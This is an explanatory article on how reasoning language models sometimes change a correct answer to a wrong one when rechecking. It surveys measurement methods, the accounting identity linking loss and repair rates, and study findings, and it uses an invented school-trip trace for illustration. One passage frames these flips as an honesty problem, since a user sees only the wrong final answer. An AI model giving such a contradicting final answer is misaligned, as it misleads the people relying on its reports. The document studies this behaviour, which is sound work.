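# Correct-to-incorrect answer flips during self-reflection in reasoning models

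## What is a correct-to-incorrect flip?

A correct-to-incorrect flip, or loss, happens when a language model reaches the right answer to a question, rechecks its work, and ends with a wrong answer. The opposite change, when rechecking turns a wrong answer into a right one, is called a repair. Both are easiest to observe in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

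A model's working is called its trace. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) contrasts reasoning models with conventional ones, which typically follow a single line of steps and stop as soon as they have a solution. A reasoning model often continues after reaching an answer. It may write one down halfway through the trace, try another method, compare the results and only then settle on a final answer. Many traces also contain remarks like "wait, let me check", which make them read as careful work.

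### Where "wait, let me check" comes from

Developers build reasoning models mainly by two kinds of training, often combined. One is reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model attempts a mathematics problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A separate reward covers the format, with the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer after it. The training method then scores each attempt against the others on the same question:

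advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts, and the four that are right get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. The score applies to the whole attempt rather than to individual steps, so a trace that found the correct answer and then dropped it gets the same reward of 0 as one that never came near it. A trace that includes three needless checks but ends with the right answer still gets the full 1.

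The other kind of training uses traces that another model has written. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an existing model to imitate traces that one of Google's Gemini models wrote for 1,000 questions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct, but they kept the others because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. DeepSeek combined the two methods for its main model, R1. Before reinforcement learning, it trained the model on several thousand traces that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational first person. It favored traces that included reflection and verification. The company warned that the vivid style of R1's reasoning mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

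Reinforcement learning seldom introduces the word "wait" into a model's output, but it can make the word more frequent. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) counted the word in the output of 120 models and training stages. Eighteen reinforcement-learning runs started from base models (models trained only to continue text) that almost never used "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Of 14 models built by training such a base on reasoning traces, 13 took up the word. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every training stage, its rate jumped from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens at the stage where reasoning traces entered the data. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13.

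Words such as "wait" and "actually" are revision markers. They signal that the model is about to reconsider, but they are distinct from the reconsidering itself. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication of DeepSeek's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without such human-sounding exclamations.

### The "aha moment"

The most famous revision marker comes from R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. An intermediate version of the model had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. It squared both sides twice and got x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. After a passage that DeepSeek left out, it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then wrote that it would re-evaluate step by step, and started again from the original equation.

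Readers had decent reasons to take this for self-correction. DeepSeek's instructions asked the model for reasoning followed by an answer and deliberately did not ask for reflection, so the behavior looked spontaneous. It also appeared while the model was improving. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its use of ten "reflective" words rose five- to sevenfold, though these include "but" and "however", which can have many other uses in a proof. DeepSeek itself wrote that with the right incentives the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies".

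Other publications repeated it. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) listed self-correction among the strategies the model had developed on its own. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported the company's account that R1 had learned on its own to check its work. The passage still appears in teaching material, including *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

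The excerpt DeepSeek published shows much less than that. It ends before the model gives any answer, so it doesn't show a right answer replacing a wrong one. The equation the model reached before the interruption is correct, and afterward the model squares the same equation in the same way. The missing part may have contained a mistake, and the full trace may have reached the right answer, but nobody can tell from the excerpt.

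The wording also predates reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, and found "Aha" and "wait" in its responses. One response reads "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." DeepSeek's own counts for R1-Zero show "wait" almost absent early in training and common only after step 8,000, which is consistent with training making a rare behavior more frequent. Liu and colleagues also suggest that some of the growth in response length came from DeepSeek's training formula, which divides by response length and so penalizes a long wrong answer less per token than a short one.

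A single excerpt cannot show that a model had a real insight, because that requires comparing it with other traces and with earlier versions of the model. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) set three conditions for real insight: earlier versions of the model fail on the problem, those versions rarely change course while working on it, and the current version's traces that change course are right more often than its traces overall. In more than a million traces from smaller models, they found that changes of course were rare and seldom helped. Whether reflection ever amounts to real checking is still disputed.

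### A loss, step by step

An invented example makes the vocabulary easier. A school sends three classes on a trip, with 48, 27 and 16 pupils. How many pupils go? The answer is 91. Suppose a model writes this trace:

> 48 + 27 = 75, and 75 + 16 = 91. So 91 pupils go. Wait, let me check. 48 + 27 = 65, and 65 + 16 = 81. So it is 81 pupils, not 91.

It then gives 81 as its final answer.

A candidate answer is any answer to the whole question that appears in the trace before the final answer. The trace has two, 91 and 81. The numbers 75 and 65 don't count, because they answer only part of the question. To find candidates, a reader needs to know what quantity the question asks for, but doesn't need to be able to work it out.

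Everything from "Wait" onward is reflection, meaning text in which the model checks or reconsiders what it has already written. Researchers define reflection differently. Kang and colleagues call whatever lies between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count a step as reflection only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning in order to monitor, evaluate or revise it.

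Long and colleagues also distinguish between rechecking and rethinking. A recheck tests an existing result without changing the method, as when the model above repeats its two additions. A rethink changes the method or the reading of the problem. The model would be rethinking if it wrote "Wait, maybe the teachers count too" and began estimating how many teachers there were. Either can turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. In the school example, the model makes its error during the recheck, when it forgets a carry in 48 + 27.

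Kang and colleagues distinguish five possible transitions from one candidate answer to the next. The numbers are from the school trip example.

| Earlier candidate | Later candidate | Example | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 91, then 91 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 81, then 81 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Correct | 81, then 91 | Repair |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 81, then 71 | No common name |
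| Correct | Wrong | 91, then 81 | Loss |

Confirmatory reflection leaves the answer unchanged, whether it is right or wrong. A model that checks the wrong answer 81 and approves it has confirmed an error. Long and colleagues apply the term "confirmatory" to rechecks of intermediate results. If the model had first written 65, noticed the missing carry and corrected it to 75 before giving any total, they would call the recheck corrective. Kang and colleagues would not count this correction, because no candidate answer had changed.

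Longer traces can contain several of these changes. If the correct answer is 91 and a model goes from 91 to 81 and back to 91, it has made one correct-to-incorrect flip and then corrected it. Comparing only the first and last answers would miss both changes, so the number of flips counted depends on which answers the researchers compare.

Correct-to-incorrect flips matter for honesty because the final answer contradicts a correct conclusion in the trace. Someone who sees only "81" gets a false answer and can't tell that the model wrote the correct one, 91, a few lines earlier. Writing 91 doesn't by itself show that the model knew it was correct. The model could have reached 91 by luck, or had no more confidence in it than in 81.

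### Who starts the second look

Studies of flips often sound as if they measure the same thing when they don't. Much depends on what sets off the second look.

In the school example, the model rechecks its answer unprompted, when it could have stopped at 91. Kang and colleagues study this setting.

Researchers can also make a model continue when it is about to stop. A reasoning model ends its trace by producing an end-of-thinking marker. In a technique Muennighoff and colleagues call budget forcing, researchers lengthen the trace by replacing that marker with the word "Wait", and the model continues from there. To shorten a trace, they insert the marker when the trace reaches a set limit. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes two variants, one that adds "Wait" a chosen number of times and one that keeps adding it until the trace reaches an exact length.

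Muennighoff and colleagues illustrate the method with an example in which their model corrects an error. Asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry", the model counted two and tried to stop. The researchers added "Wait", and the model reread the question, spelled the word out again and found three. It attributed its first answer to "a quick reading of the word", but it had been ready to submit that answer before the researchers intervened. The method can also add "Wait" after a correct answer, when there is no error to fix.

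In a third kind of study, researchers ask the model to review its answer after it has finished. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other conventional models, before reasoning models were available. They had the model answer a question and criticize its answer, then asked the question again with the criticism attached. One of their review prompts began "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect". Even careful wording like this adds text to the conversation, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a review prompt can bias a model away from an answer that was already the best it could give.

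Some experiments combine features of budget forcing and review. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let a model complete its response, then queried it again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". The wording resembles budget forcing, but the model had already finished its answer, as in a review.

These differences affect which answers get rechecked. A model that rechecks unprompted may do so more often for uncertain answers than for confident ones. Budget forcing instead extends traces that the model would have ended. A review request may also hint that something is wrong. The loss rate, the share of initially correct answers that end up wrong, can therefore differ between the settings even for the same model and questions.

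## How are flips found and counted?

To count flips, researchers need at least two answers from the same model to the same question, and they must grade them all by the same rule. Final answers are easy to find because models usually put them in a box or after a set phrase. Earlier answers are scattered through a trace that may run to thousands of words, and researchers look for them in several ways.

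### Finding answers inside a trace

Kang and colleagues used a second language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to find the answers in each trace. This extractor receives the problem and the trace with its lines numbered, and it lists each line that contains an answer, along with that answer. It is told not to judge whether any answer is correct, but it may carry out a trivial last step. For example, if the problem asks for the remainder when N is divided by 1,000 and a line reads "N = 123456", the extractor records 456. A separate rule-based program then compares each recorded answer with the known correct answer.

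Four people checked 426 extracted answers from 100 traces. They judged that 94.1% came from lines that actually presented an answer, and that 94.0% had a form the grading program could use. They saw only what the extractor had found, so the check measured false finds but not missed answers. A missed answer can hide a flip. If the correct answer is 91 and a trace runs 91, 81, 91, an extractor that misses the 81 records two correct answers and no flip.

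The instructions also affect the count in other ways. The extractor records an answer every time the trace restates it. If a trace contains "So 91 pupils go" and then "Answer: 91" on the next line, the second line counts as a confirmatory reflection, even though the model checked nothing in between. A tentative "So the answer is 5?" also counts as a candidate answer, so a model that makes a guess and then drops it is counted as having flipped.

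Another method, which takes less compute, is to search for fixed text patterns. *Know When to Stop* (2026) looks for boxed expressions, the phrase "the answer is X" and similar wording. This always gives the same result on the same trace, but it misses answers phrased in ways the patterns don't cover. The paper counts a trace as "answer drift" if its final answer is wrong and any earlier candidate was correct. For example, if the correct answer is 91, a trace that runs 81, 91, 81 counts as drift even though its first answer was also wrong.

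### Cutting the trace and forcing an answer

A candidate answer in the trace may differ from the answer the model would give if it had to stop there. Researchers can test this by ending the trace at that point, as in budget forcing, and letting the model answer. Kang and colleagues did this while preparing training data, and the forced answer differed from the candidate in fewer than 0.5% of traces. But they had kept only traces that ended correctly and contained the correct answer more than six times. The model was probably quite settled on its answer in these traces, and the sample excluded any trace that went from a correct answer to an incorrect final one.

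Forcing a single answer at each cut can also produce apparent flips by chance. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly at each of two points in its trace. With one answer drawn at each point, the first will be right and the second wrong 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). These pairs would look like correct-to-incorrect flips even though the model's chance of answering correctly hasn't changed.

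Drawing many answers at each cut avoids this problem. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) cut the traces of two small DeepSeek reasoning models about every 1,000 tokens, drew 100 answers at each cut and measured the pass rate, which is the share of answers that were correct. They also cut traces at the word "Wait" to see how the pass rate changed from one self-correction to the next, but only in traces that ended correctly. Most changes were small, some were negative and a few were large gains. Because of that restriction, the comparison can show temporary drops in the pass rate but not flips that left the final answer wrong.

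Measuring pass rates takes many sampled answers, and the estimates are still fairly rough. With 100 answers and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two cuts could easily be noise. Very low rates are often missed entirely, since about 61% of 100-answer samples contain no correct answers when the true rate is 0.5%. The model could also write up to 1,024 tokens when giving its forced answer, which is enough to continue solving an easier problem.

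### Comparing budgets and comparing passes

Budget forcing lets researchers collect a series of answers without searching the trace. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's answer at 32 token budgets, from 500 to 16,000 in steps of 500, and compared each answer with the next. They call a change from correct to incorrect a negative flip and a change from incorrect to correct a positive flip. Their flip ratio is the number of negative flips divided by the number of positive flips, so a ratio above 1 means that further thinking loses more correct answers than it gains.

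This method misses any answer that appears and disappears within one 500-token step. It also doesn't distinguish forced guesses from answers the model worked out. If the model guesses correctly at 500 tokens and answers incorrectly at 1,000, the method counts a loss even though the model had never solved the problem.

When a model reviews a finished answer, the first and second answers are both already on record, so counting flips depends on keeping them paired. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) sets out the requirements for a valid paired count. The problems and the grading rule must be the same before and after the second step, and researchers must specify exactly what that step does. Both grades must also apply to an answer. If the second step only judges whether the first answer is right, there is no second answer to grade, and the result measures the quality of the verdicts.

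Even careful accuracy figures give little information about flips unless each problem's answers before and after review are paired. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 had 191 of 200 school mathematics problems right before reviewing its answers and 183 right afterward. Reitich calculates the range of flips consistent with these totals. Losses must exceed repairs by eight, and only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so there were between 0 and 9 repairs and between 8 and 17 losses. The loss rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, and the repair rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

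### The accounting rule

With paired answers, the change in accuracy can be calculated from the flips. For example, a model might first answer 800 of 1,000 problems correctly, then recheck every answer with a loss rate of 2% and a repair rate of 15%.

| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 784 | 16 | 800 |
| Wrong at first | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 814 | 186 | 1,000 |

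The model changes 2% of its 800 correct answers to incorrect ones, which is 16, and corrects 15% of its 200 incorrect answers, which is 30. The net gain is 14 correct answers, so accuracy rises from 80% to 81.4%.

In general, the answers that are right at the end are those that started right and stayed right, plus those that started wrong and were repaired:

final accuracy = first accuracy × (1 − loss rate) + (1 − first accuracy) × repair rate

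Multiplying out the first term gives the usual form:

final accuracy = first accuracy + (1 − first accuracy) × repair rate − first accuracy × loss rate

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) uses the first version and treats its two parts as separate abilities, one to keep right answers and one to fix wrong ones. Reitich uses the second and points out that it is an identity, so it holds exactly for any set of paired answers, whatever caused the changes.

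Rechecking improves accuracy only if repairs outnumber losses, which means that (1 − first accuracy) × repair rate must be larger than first accuracy × loss rate. Rearranged, the break-even condition is:

repair rate > loss rate × first accuracy / (1 − first accuracy)

At 80% first accuracy the multiplier is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so with a 2% loss rate, the repair rate must be above 8% for checking to raise accuracy. At 90% the multiplier is 9, and the repair rate must be above 18%. The model in the example repairs 15%, so on easier problems where it starts at 90%, it would lose 18 answers per 1,000 and repair 15, and checking would lower its accuracy instead of raising it. At 95% the multiplier is 19, and if the loss rate is above 1/19, or about 5.3%, even repairing every wrong answer can't make up for the losses.

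The more often a model's first answer is correct, the more correct answers rechecking puts at risk and the fewer errors there are to find.

The same rule can be applied round after round. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that both rates stay constant from one round to the next, and reports experiments in support. Accuracy then moves toward the level at which losses and repairs balance:

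long-run accuracy = repair rate / (repair rate + loss rate)

If each round corrects 15% of wrong answers and flips 2% of correct ones, accuracy approaches about 88.2%. The distance to this level shrinks by 17% each round, so a model that starts at 80% reaches 81.4% after one round and about 87% after ten. A model that starts at 95% falls toward the same level. This calculation assumes constant rates, which may not hold because the errors that remain after several rounds are likely to be harder to correct.

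Loss and repair rates also apply only to the set-up in which they were measured. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 and Mistral, two conventional models, the same 500 arithmetic problems, then had each model solve them again after seeing the other's worked solutions. Llama lost 114 of its 419 correct answers and repaired 32 of its 81 wrong ones, while Mistral lost 10 of 173 and repaired 263 of 327. The rates depend on the mix of problems too. Reitich used Mistral's rates from one sample to predict its second-attempt accuracy on another sample, whose expressions were all nested to the same depth. The predictions were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points using overall rates, and 3.8 using separate rates for each depth.

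The accounting rule can also be used to check published counts. On any one problem, losses and repairs must alternate, because a model can't lose a correct answer twice without recovering it in between. Repairs can therefore exceed losses by at most one per problem. Zhou and colleagues tested 60 competition problems, so the excess should be at most 60, but for budgets from 1,000 tokens upward they report 142 repairs and 31 losses, an excess of 111. From 8,000 tokens upward they report 43 repairs and 61 losses, which should mean falling accuracy, yet their reported accuracy rises from 53.8% at 8,000 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000. Losses counted from a later starting point should also be a subset of those counted from an earlier one, but the reported losses grow from 31 to 83. Something is wrong with these counts, and the paper's finding that losses overtake repairs at about 7,000 tokens on these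 problems depends on them.

### Choosing a denominator

Two studies can observe the same flips and report very different percentages. Suppose each of the 1,000 traces in the example contains five candidate answers, and so four transitions between them. Suppose also that the answer changes at most once in each trace.

| Divided by | 16 losses | 30 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 transitions | 0.4% | 0.75% |
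| All 1,000 traces | 1.6% | 3% |
| First answers that could change this way (800 right, 200 wrong) | 2% | 15% |
| Final answers of the resulting kind (186 wrong, 814 right) | 8.6% | 3.7% |

Fewer than 1% of this model's reflections repair an error, yet the model repairs 15% of its errors. Reflection looks almost useless by the first measure and quite valuable by the second. The last row shows that about one in twelve wrong final answers replaced a correct one, which matters to someone debugging the model.

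Kang and colleagues divide by all transitions, so their well-known finding that over 90% of reflections are confirmatory gives a share of transitions, not of traces or problems. A model can lower its flip share on this measure by repeating itself. If repetition gave each trace in the example nine candidates instead of five, the loss share would fall from 0.4% to 0.2% with no change in outcomes.

Repetition also varies between problems. Magistral-Small, one of the eight models in the study, produced an average of 9.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, and 3.9 on the 2024 AIME. Its average MATH-500 trace contributed nearly three times as many transitions. But the researchers collected 32 traces for every AIME problem and one for every MATH-500 problem, so 60 AIME problems supplied 1,920 of each model's 3,427 traces. Both differences affect the pooled percentages.

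The loss rate and repair rate avoid most of these complications because each first answer counts once, but neither rate is enough on its own. In another experiment, Reitich took 357 programs by Llama 3.2 that passed their tests and had the model revise them. The model broke 28 of them, a loss rate of 7.8%. When it also received material from Mistral, it broke 100. This is good evidence that the extra material increased the damage, but the experiment could not show a benefit because the sample had no incorrect programs to repair.

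### What two independent attempts would give

Some flips would occur even if reflection had no effect. Most models generate text partly at random, so a model that answers the same question twice may be right once and wrong once. A fair test of reflection has to account for this randomness.

Suppose a model's chance of solving a certain problem is p, and that it makes two attempts with no memory of the first during the second. The chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is p × (1 − p). The chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is (1 − p) × p, which is the same number. Adding up over all the problems:

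expected losses = expected repairs = sum of p(1 − p)

The value of p can differ from problem to problem, and the two totals will still be equal.

A second, independent attempt can produce many flips even though the model checks nothing. For example, a model that always solves 700 of 1,000 problems, never solves 100, and solves the other 200 half the time gets 800 right on average at the first attempt. A second attempt should produce 200 × 0.25 = 50 losses and 50 repairs. The repair rate is then 50 out of 200, or 25%, which is higher than in the earlier example. If the model instead had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its first-attempt accuracy would still be 80%, but there would be 160 losses and 160 repairs, for a repair rate of 80%.

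So the useful measure is the imbalance between repairs and losses. A dramatic repair or a high repair rate doesn't show that reflection works, and a loss doesn't show that reflection caused it. If the two attempts are independent, each flip is equally likely to be a repair or a loss. In the earlier example, 30 of the 46 flips were repairs. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty, so even a test with 1,000 problems would give only modest evidence of a benefit.

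A model can see its first answer when it reflects, so its second answer isn't independent of the first. If it often just copies the first answer, there will be fewer flips in both directions than the baseline predicts. Such a shortfall shows that the model tends to keep its first answer, but not whether it checked that answer well or didn't check it at all. Equal numbers of losses and repairs mean that reflection left accuracy unchanged, though it may still have corrected some answers and made as many others wrong.

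Wolf and colleagues use a mathematical model to study when attempts that build on one another should beat independent ones. If a solution has n steps and each is right with probability p, a fresh attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 90% per step, that is 12% for 20 steps and about 0.003% for 100. In their model, reflection marks one step of a failed attempt as wrong, which makes that step less likely in later attempts. Marking the earliest mistake rules out everything built on it, and the number of attempts needed then grows only polynomially with the number of steps. If reflection catches only mistakes in the second half of the solution, the chance of getting the first step wrong stays the same through nearly 2^(n/2) failed attempts.

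The favorable result assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has already marked as wrong, but actual models often do. Wolf and colleagues found such loops in 48% of failed traces from the smaller of the two DeepSeek models with ordinary random sampling, and in 83% when the model always chose the most likely next token.

### When the grading goes wrong

Flips are so rare that small measurement errors can badly distort their count. In the traces that Kang and colleagues studied, repairs mostly made up less than 2% of transitions, while about 6% of the extracted answers in their human check were faulty. If the extractor misreads one correct answer in the middle of a trace, the record will show a false loss and, at the next candidate, a false repair. Most of the faults can't have had this effect, or recorded flips would be more common. But with a 6% error rate, a large part of a 1%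 or 2% share could still be false.

When a study compares the first candidate with the final answer, most extraction and grading errors affect the first, because the final answer is easy to find and grade. Suppose the extractor misreads 3% of the 800 correct first answers in the example. Those 24 answers would look like repairs, nearly as many as the 30 real ones, and there would be few false losses to offset them.

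Format can do the same thing. A model may run out of tokens before stating its answer, or state it in a form that the grading program can't read. The program marks it wrong. If the model then reviews its work and writes the answer out properly, the record shows a repair. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separate such cases with another exact identity:

change in accuracy = change where both answers were readable + gains from answers that became readable − losses from answers that became unreadable

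In the example, suppose that 20 of the 30 repairs were answers that the program couldn't read the first time. Only 10 repairs remain among the readable pairs, against 16 losses. The apparent gain of 14 then combines a net loss of 6 with 20 answers that became readable.

Chen and colleagues found that this can reverse a result. They tested open models of up to 12 billion parameters with long-reasoning mode switched off. Under the original prompts, the models often ran out of tokens before finishing their reviewed answers, and reviewing seemed to lower accuracy. Under improved prompts, most of the remaining unreadable answers were first answers, and reviewing seemed to raise accuracy for the same models and tasks. Among pairs with two readable answers, reviewing changed accuracy little under either set of prompts.

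When an unreadable answer becomes readable, the model could also have changed its answer. To test this, the researchers kept the text of both answers fixed, added a line asking for the final answer, and let the model produce only a valid option letter or a number. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this removed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of reviewing and the effect among readable pairs. Part of the gap remained in the two combinations with the largest apparent effects. The test has a weakness because the added line is a small new question, and the model may settle on an answer that its original text had left open.

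### Using a model as the judge

Comparing candidate answers misses corrections to intermediate steps, so researchers often count these by having another language model read the trace and label each sentence. The labels depend on the judge model, and Kou and colleagues found that they can be badly misleading.

The researchers wanted to know whether OLMo-3 revised its work more or less often as reinforcement learning went on. Their main judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small conventional model. To check its labels, they took 60 sentences, some that OLMo-3 wrote before reinforcement learning and some from a late stage of the training. Ten annotators with PhD-level training, who had not seen the judge's labels, discussed each sentence and agreed on whether it was a revision. The researchers had deliberately sampled some kinds of sentence more heavily than others, so they weighted the results to estimate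 the share of revisions in the full text.

| Who labeled the sentences | Before reinforcement learning | Late in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Human experts | 1.3% | 15.9% |

Revisions had halved according to the main judge but had become about twelve times as common according to the experts. The experts' later figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 36.0%, but even the lower bound is above their starting figure.

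Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of a judge's quality, gave little indication of the problem. It is 0 for chance agreement with the experts and 1 for perfect agreement, and it was 0.64 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b. Despite these fairly close scores, the two judges produced opposite trends. Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes were concentrated in the earlier text, where it marked many revisions that the experts didn't. If it had made each kind of mistake at the same rate in both texts, the measured change would have been too small but in the right direction. Following a rule they had set before the audit, Kou and colleagues moved the results that relied on the judge out of the main part of their paper.

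The same judge did worse at labeling what a model wrote after Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait" or another word into its trace. In a check of 40 passages, it caught only 26.8% of the revisions that experts identified. They also tried using a simple rule instead of a judge, counting a revision whenever the model restated its last quantity with a different value. A third language model reviewed 50 of the cases the rule flagged and confirmed 5. Because neither method was reliable, they called the insertion experiment inconclusive.

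## How often does a model's own rechecking change its answer?

A reasoning model that rechecks its answer unprompted nearly always keeps it. In the largest count, Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reflections between consecutive candidate answers left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong one. But these percentages are out of all such reflections, so even a tiny share of corrections can fix many of a model's errors.

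### Changes from the first answer to the last

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. All the problems were mathematical. Besides the AIME and MATH-500 problems, they included 83 from the AMC, an easier American competition, and 675 olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench. Four of the models were trained with reinforcement learning and four on other models' traces, and both groups mostly confirmed their answers.

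Averaged over the five problem sets, final answers were correct 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more often than first candidate answers. Kang and colleagues report that models used between 16.8% and 47.8% of their tokens to achieve this gain, although the token counts in their appendix work out to 15.0% to 40.6%.

They show the share of losses only in a chart, but their accuracy figures put an upper limit on it. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced one trace for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Its first candidate answer was right on 461 problems and its final answer on 487, so repairs outnumbered losses by 26. Only 13 final answers were wrong, so the model lost at most 13 of its 461 right first answers, or 2.8%. It must also have repaired at least 26 of its 39 wrong first answers, or two-thirds.

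Those 26 repairs are only 0.9% of Qwen3-8B's transitions on MATH-500, where it produced an average of 6.94 candidates per trace, or about 2,970 transitions in total. The other models show the same contrast. The lower bounds on their repair rates on MATH-500 range from 29% for a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces to 67% for DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1.

Some of these repairs are probably extraction errors, since the extractor's error rate of about 6% is close to the 7.8% error rate of Qwen3-8B's first candidates on MATH-500. The average gains across the eight models also fit this explanation. They were 6.0 points on OlympiadBench, where many answers are formulas or sets of values, but 0.6 points on the 2024 AIME and 2.1 on the 2025 AIME, where every answer is a whole number and harder to misread.

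In 3 of the 40 combinations of model and problem set, final answers were less accurate than first candidates. The largest drop was on the AMC problems, where the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1-0528's traces fell from 92.8% to 90.7%. That drop means at least seven of the model's 332 traces had a correct first candidate but an incorrect final answer.

Reasoning models often work out an answer and then add a passage checking it. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the answers before and after that passage. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, in each case by changing the format. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected none and replaced three right answers with wrong ones.

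The paper's text gives no totals for these counts, but Chen and colleagues ran a further experiment on 62 wrong answers that the two models had failed to correct. If those came from the same traces, the models together repaired at most 5 of 67 wrong answers, or about 7%. This is well below the repair rates on MATH-500, probably in part because Kang and colleagues' first candidates include tentative guesses, which a model is more likely to replace than an answer it has finished working out.

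### Easier problems get more rechecks

Six of the eight models Kang and colleagues studied checked their work more often on easier problems, even though models make more mistakes on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1-0528, for example, produced an average of 6.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and 3.7 on the much harder 2024 AIME. The two exceptions were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces.

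Long and colleagues found the same tendency with a different measure. They had GPT-5 label each step in four models' traces as reflective or not. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of the total, and the share was highest on MATH-500 for all four models. About 40% to 58% of Qwen3-8B's reflections were rechecks rather than rethinks, with larger shares on the easier problems.

Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty, but their token counts suggest a milder conclusion. All eight models wrote less after their first candidate answer on MATH-500 than on the harder 2024 AIME. DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 2,194 tokens after that point on MATH-500 and 3,450 on the AIME. It wrote roughly 410 tokens per transition on MATH-500 and 1,300 on the AIME, so it checked answers to easy problems more often but more briefly. Redoing a short solution takes little text,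 which alone could make checks more frequent on easy problems. Even so, about half of the model's average MATH-500 trace came after its first candidate answer.

The relationship between reflection and problem difficulty also makes it hard to judge reflection by comparing right and wrong traces. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on 1,921 mathematical traces from MiniMax-M2, a newer model. Self-checking made up a larger share of the traces that ended in right answers than of those that ended in wrong ones, which was not the case for the earlier models. The newer model may check its work better, but problem difficulty could also explain the difference. Right answers come disproportionately from easy problems, so if MiniMax-M2 also checks easy problems more often, the same pattern would appear even if its checks never fixed anything.

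### Rechecks of intermediate steps

Counts of candidate answers leave out corrections to intermediate steps. In a geometry example from Chen and colleagues, the model calculated that a triangle had an area of 81, although the problem gave an area of 288 for part of that triangle. The model then wrote that the coordinates it had used were only for the drawing, and started over.

Long and colleagues found that 85% to 95% of rechecks of intermediate results were confirmatory. To test GPT-5's labels, a human expert independently labeled 1,000 reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7%. The expert found 518 rethinks, 428 confirmatory rechecks and 54 corrective ones. About one recheck in nine therefore corrected something, which is much higher than the rate of repairs between candidate answers. This may be partly because a model has already fixed some of its mistakes by the time it reaches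 an answer.

GPT-5 was instructed to label a recheck corrective only if it replaced a wrong result with a right one and introduced no new error. Every other recheck counted as confirmatory, including one that missed a real mistake or turned a right result into a wrong one. In the school-trip example, the recheck that changed 91 to 81 would be labeled confirmatory. The 85% to 95% therefore includes an unknown number of harmful rechecks.

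The corrective share also depends on how researchers collect the rechecks. For a later experiment, Long and colleagues gathered about 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems and again used GPT-5 to judge them. About 30% counted as necessary, meaning they found or corrected an error, compared with 5% to 15% in the main analysis. The researchers don't explain the difference, but for the later experiment they used different problems and a different labeling procedure, and they discarded cases that GPT-5 couldn't decide.

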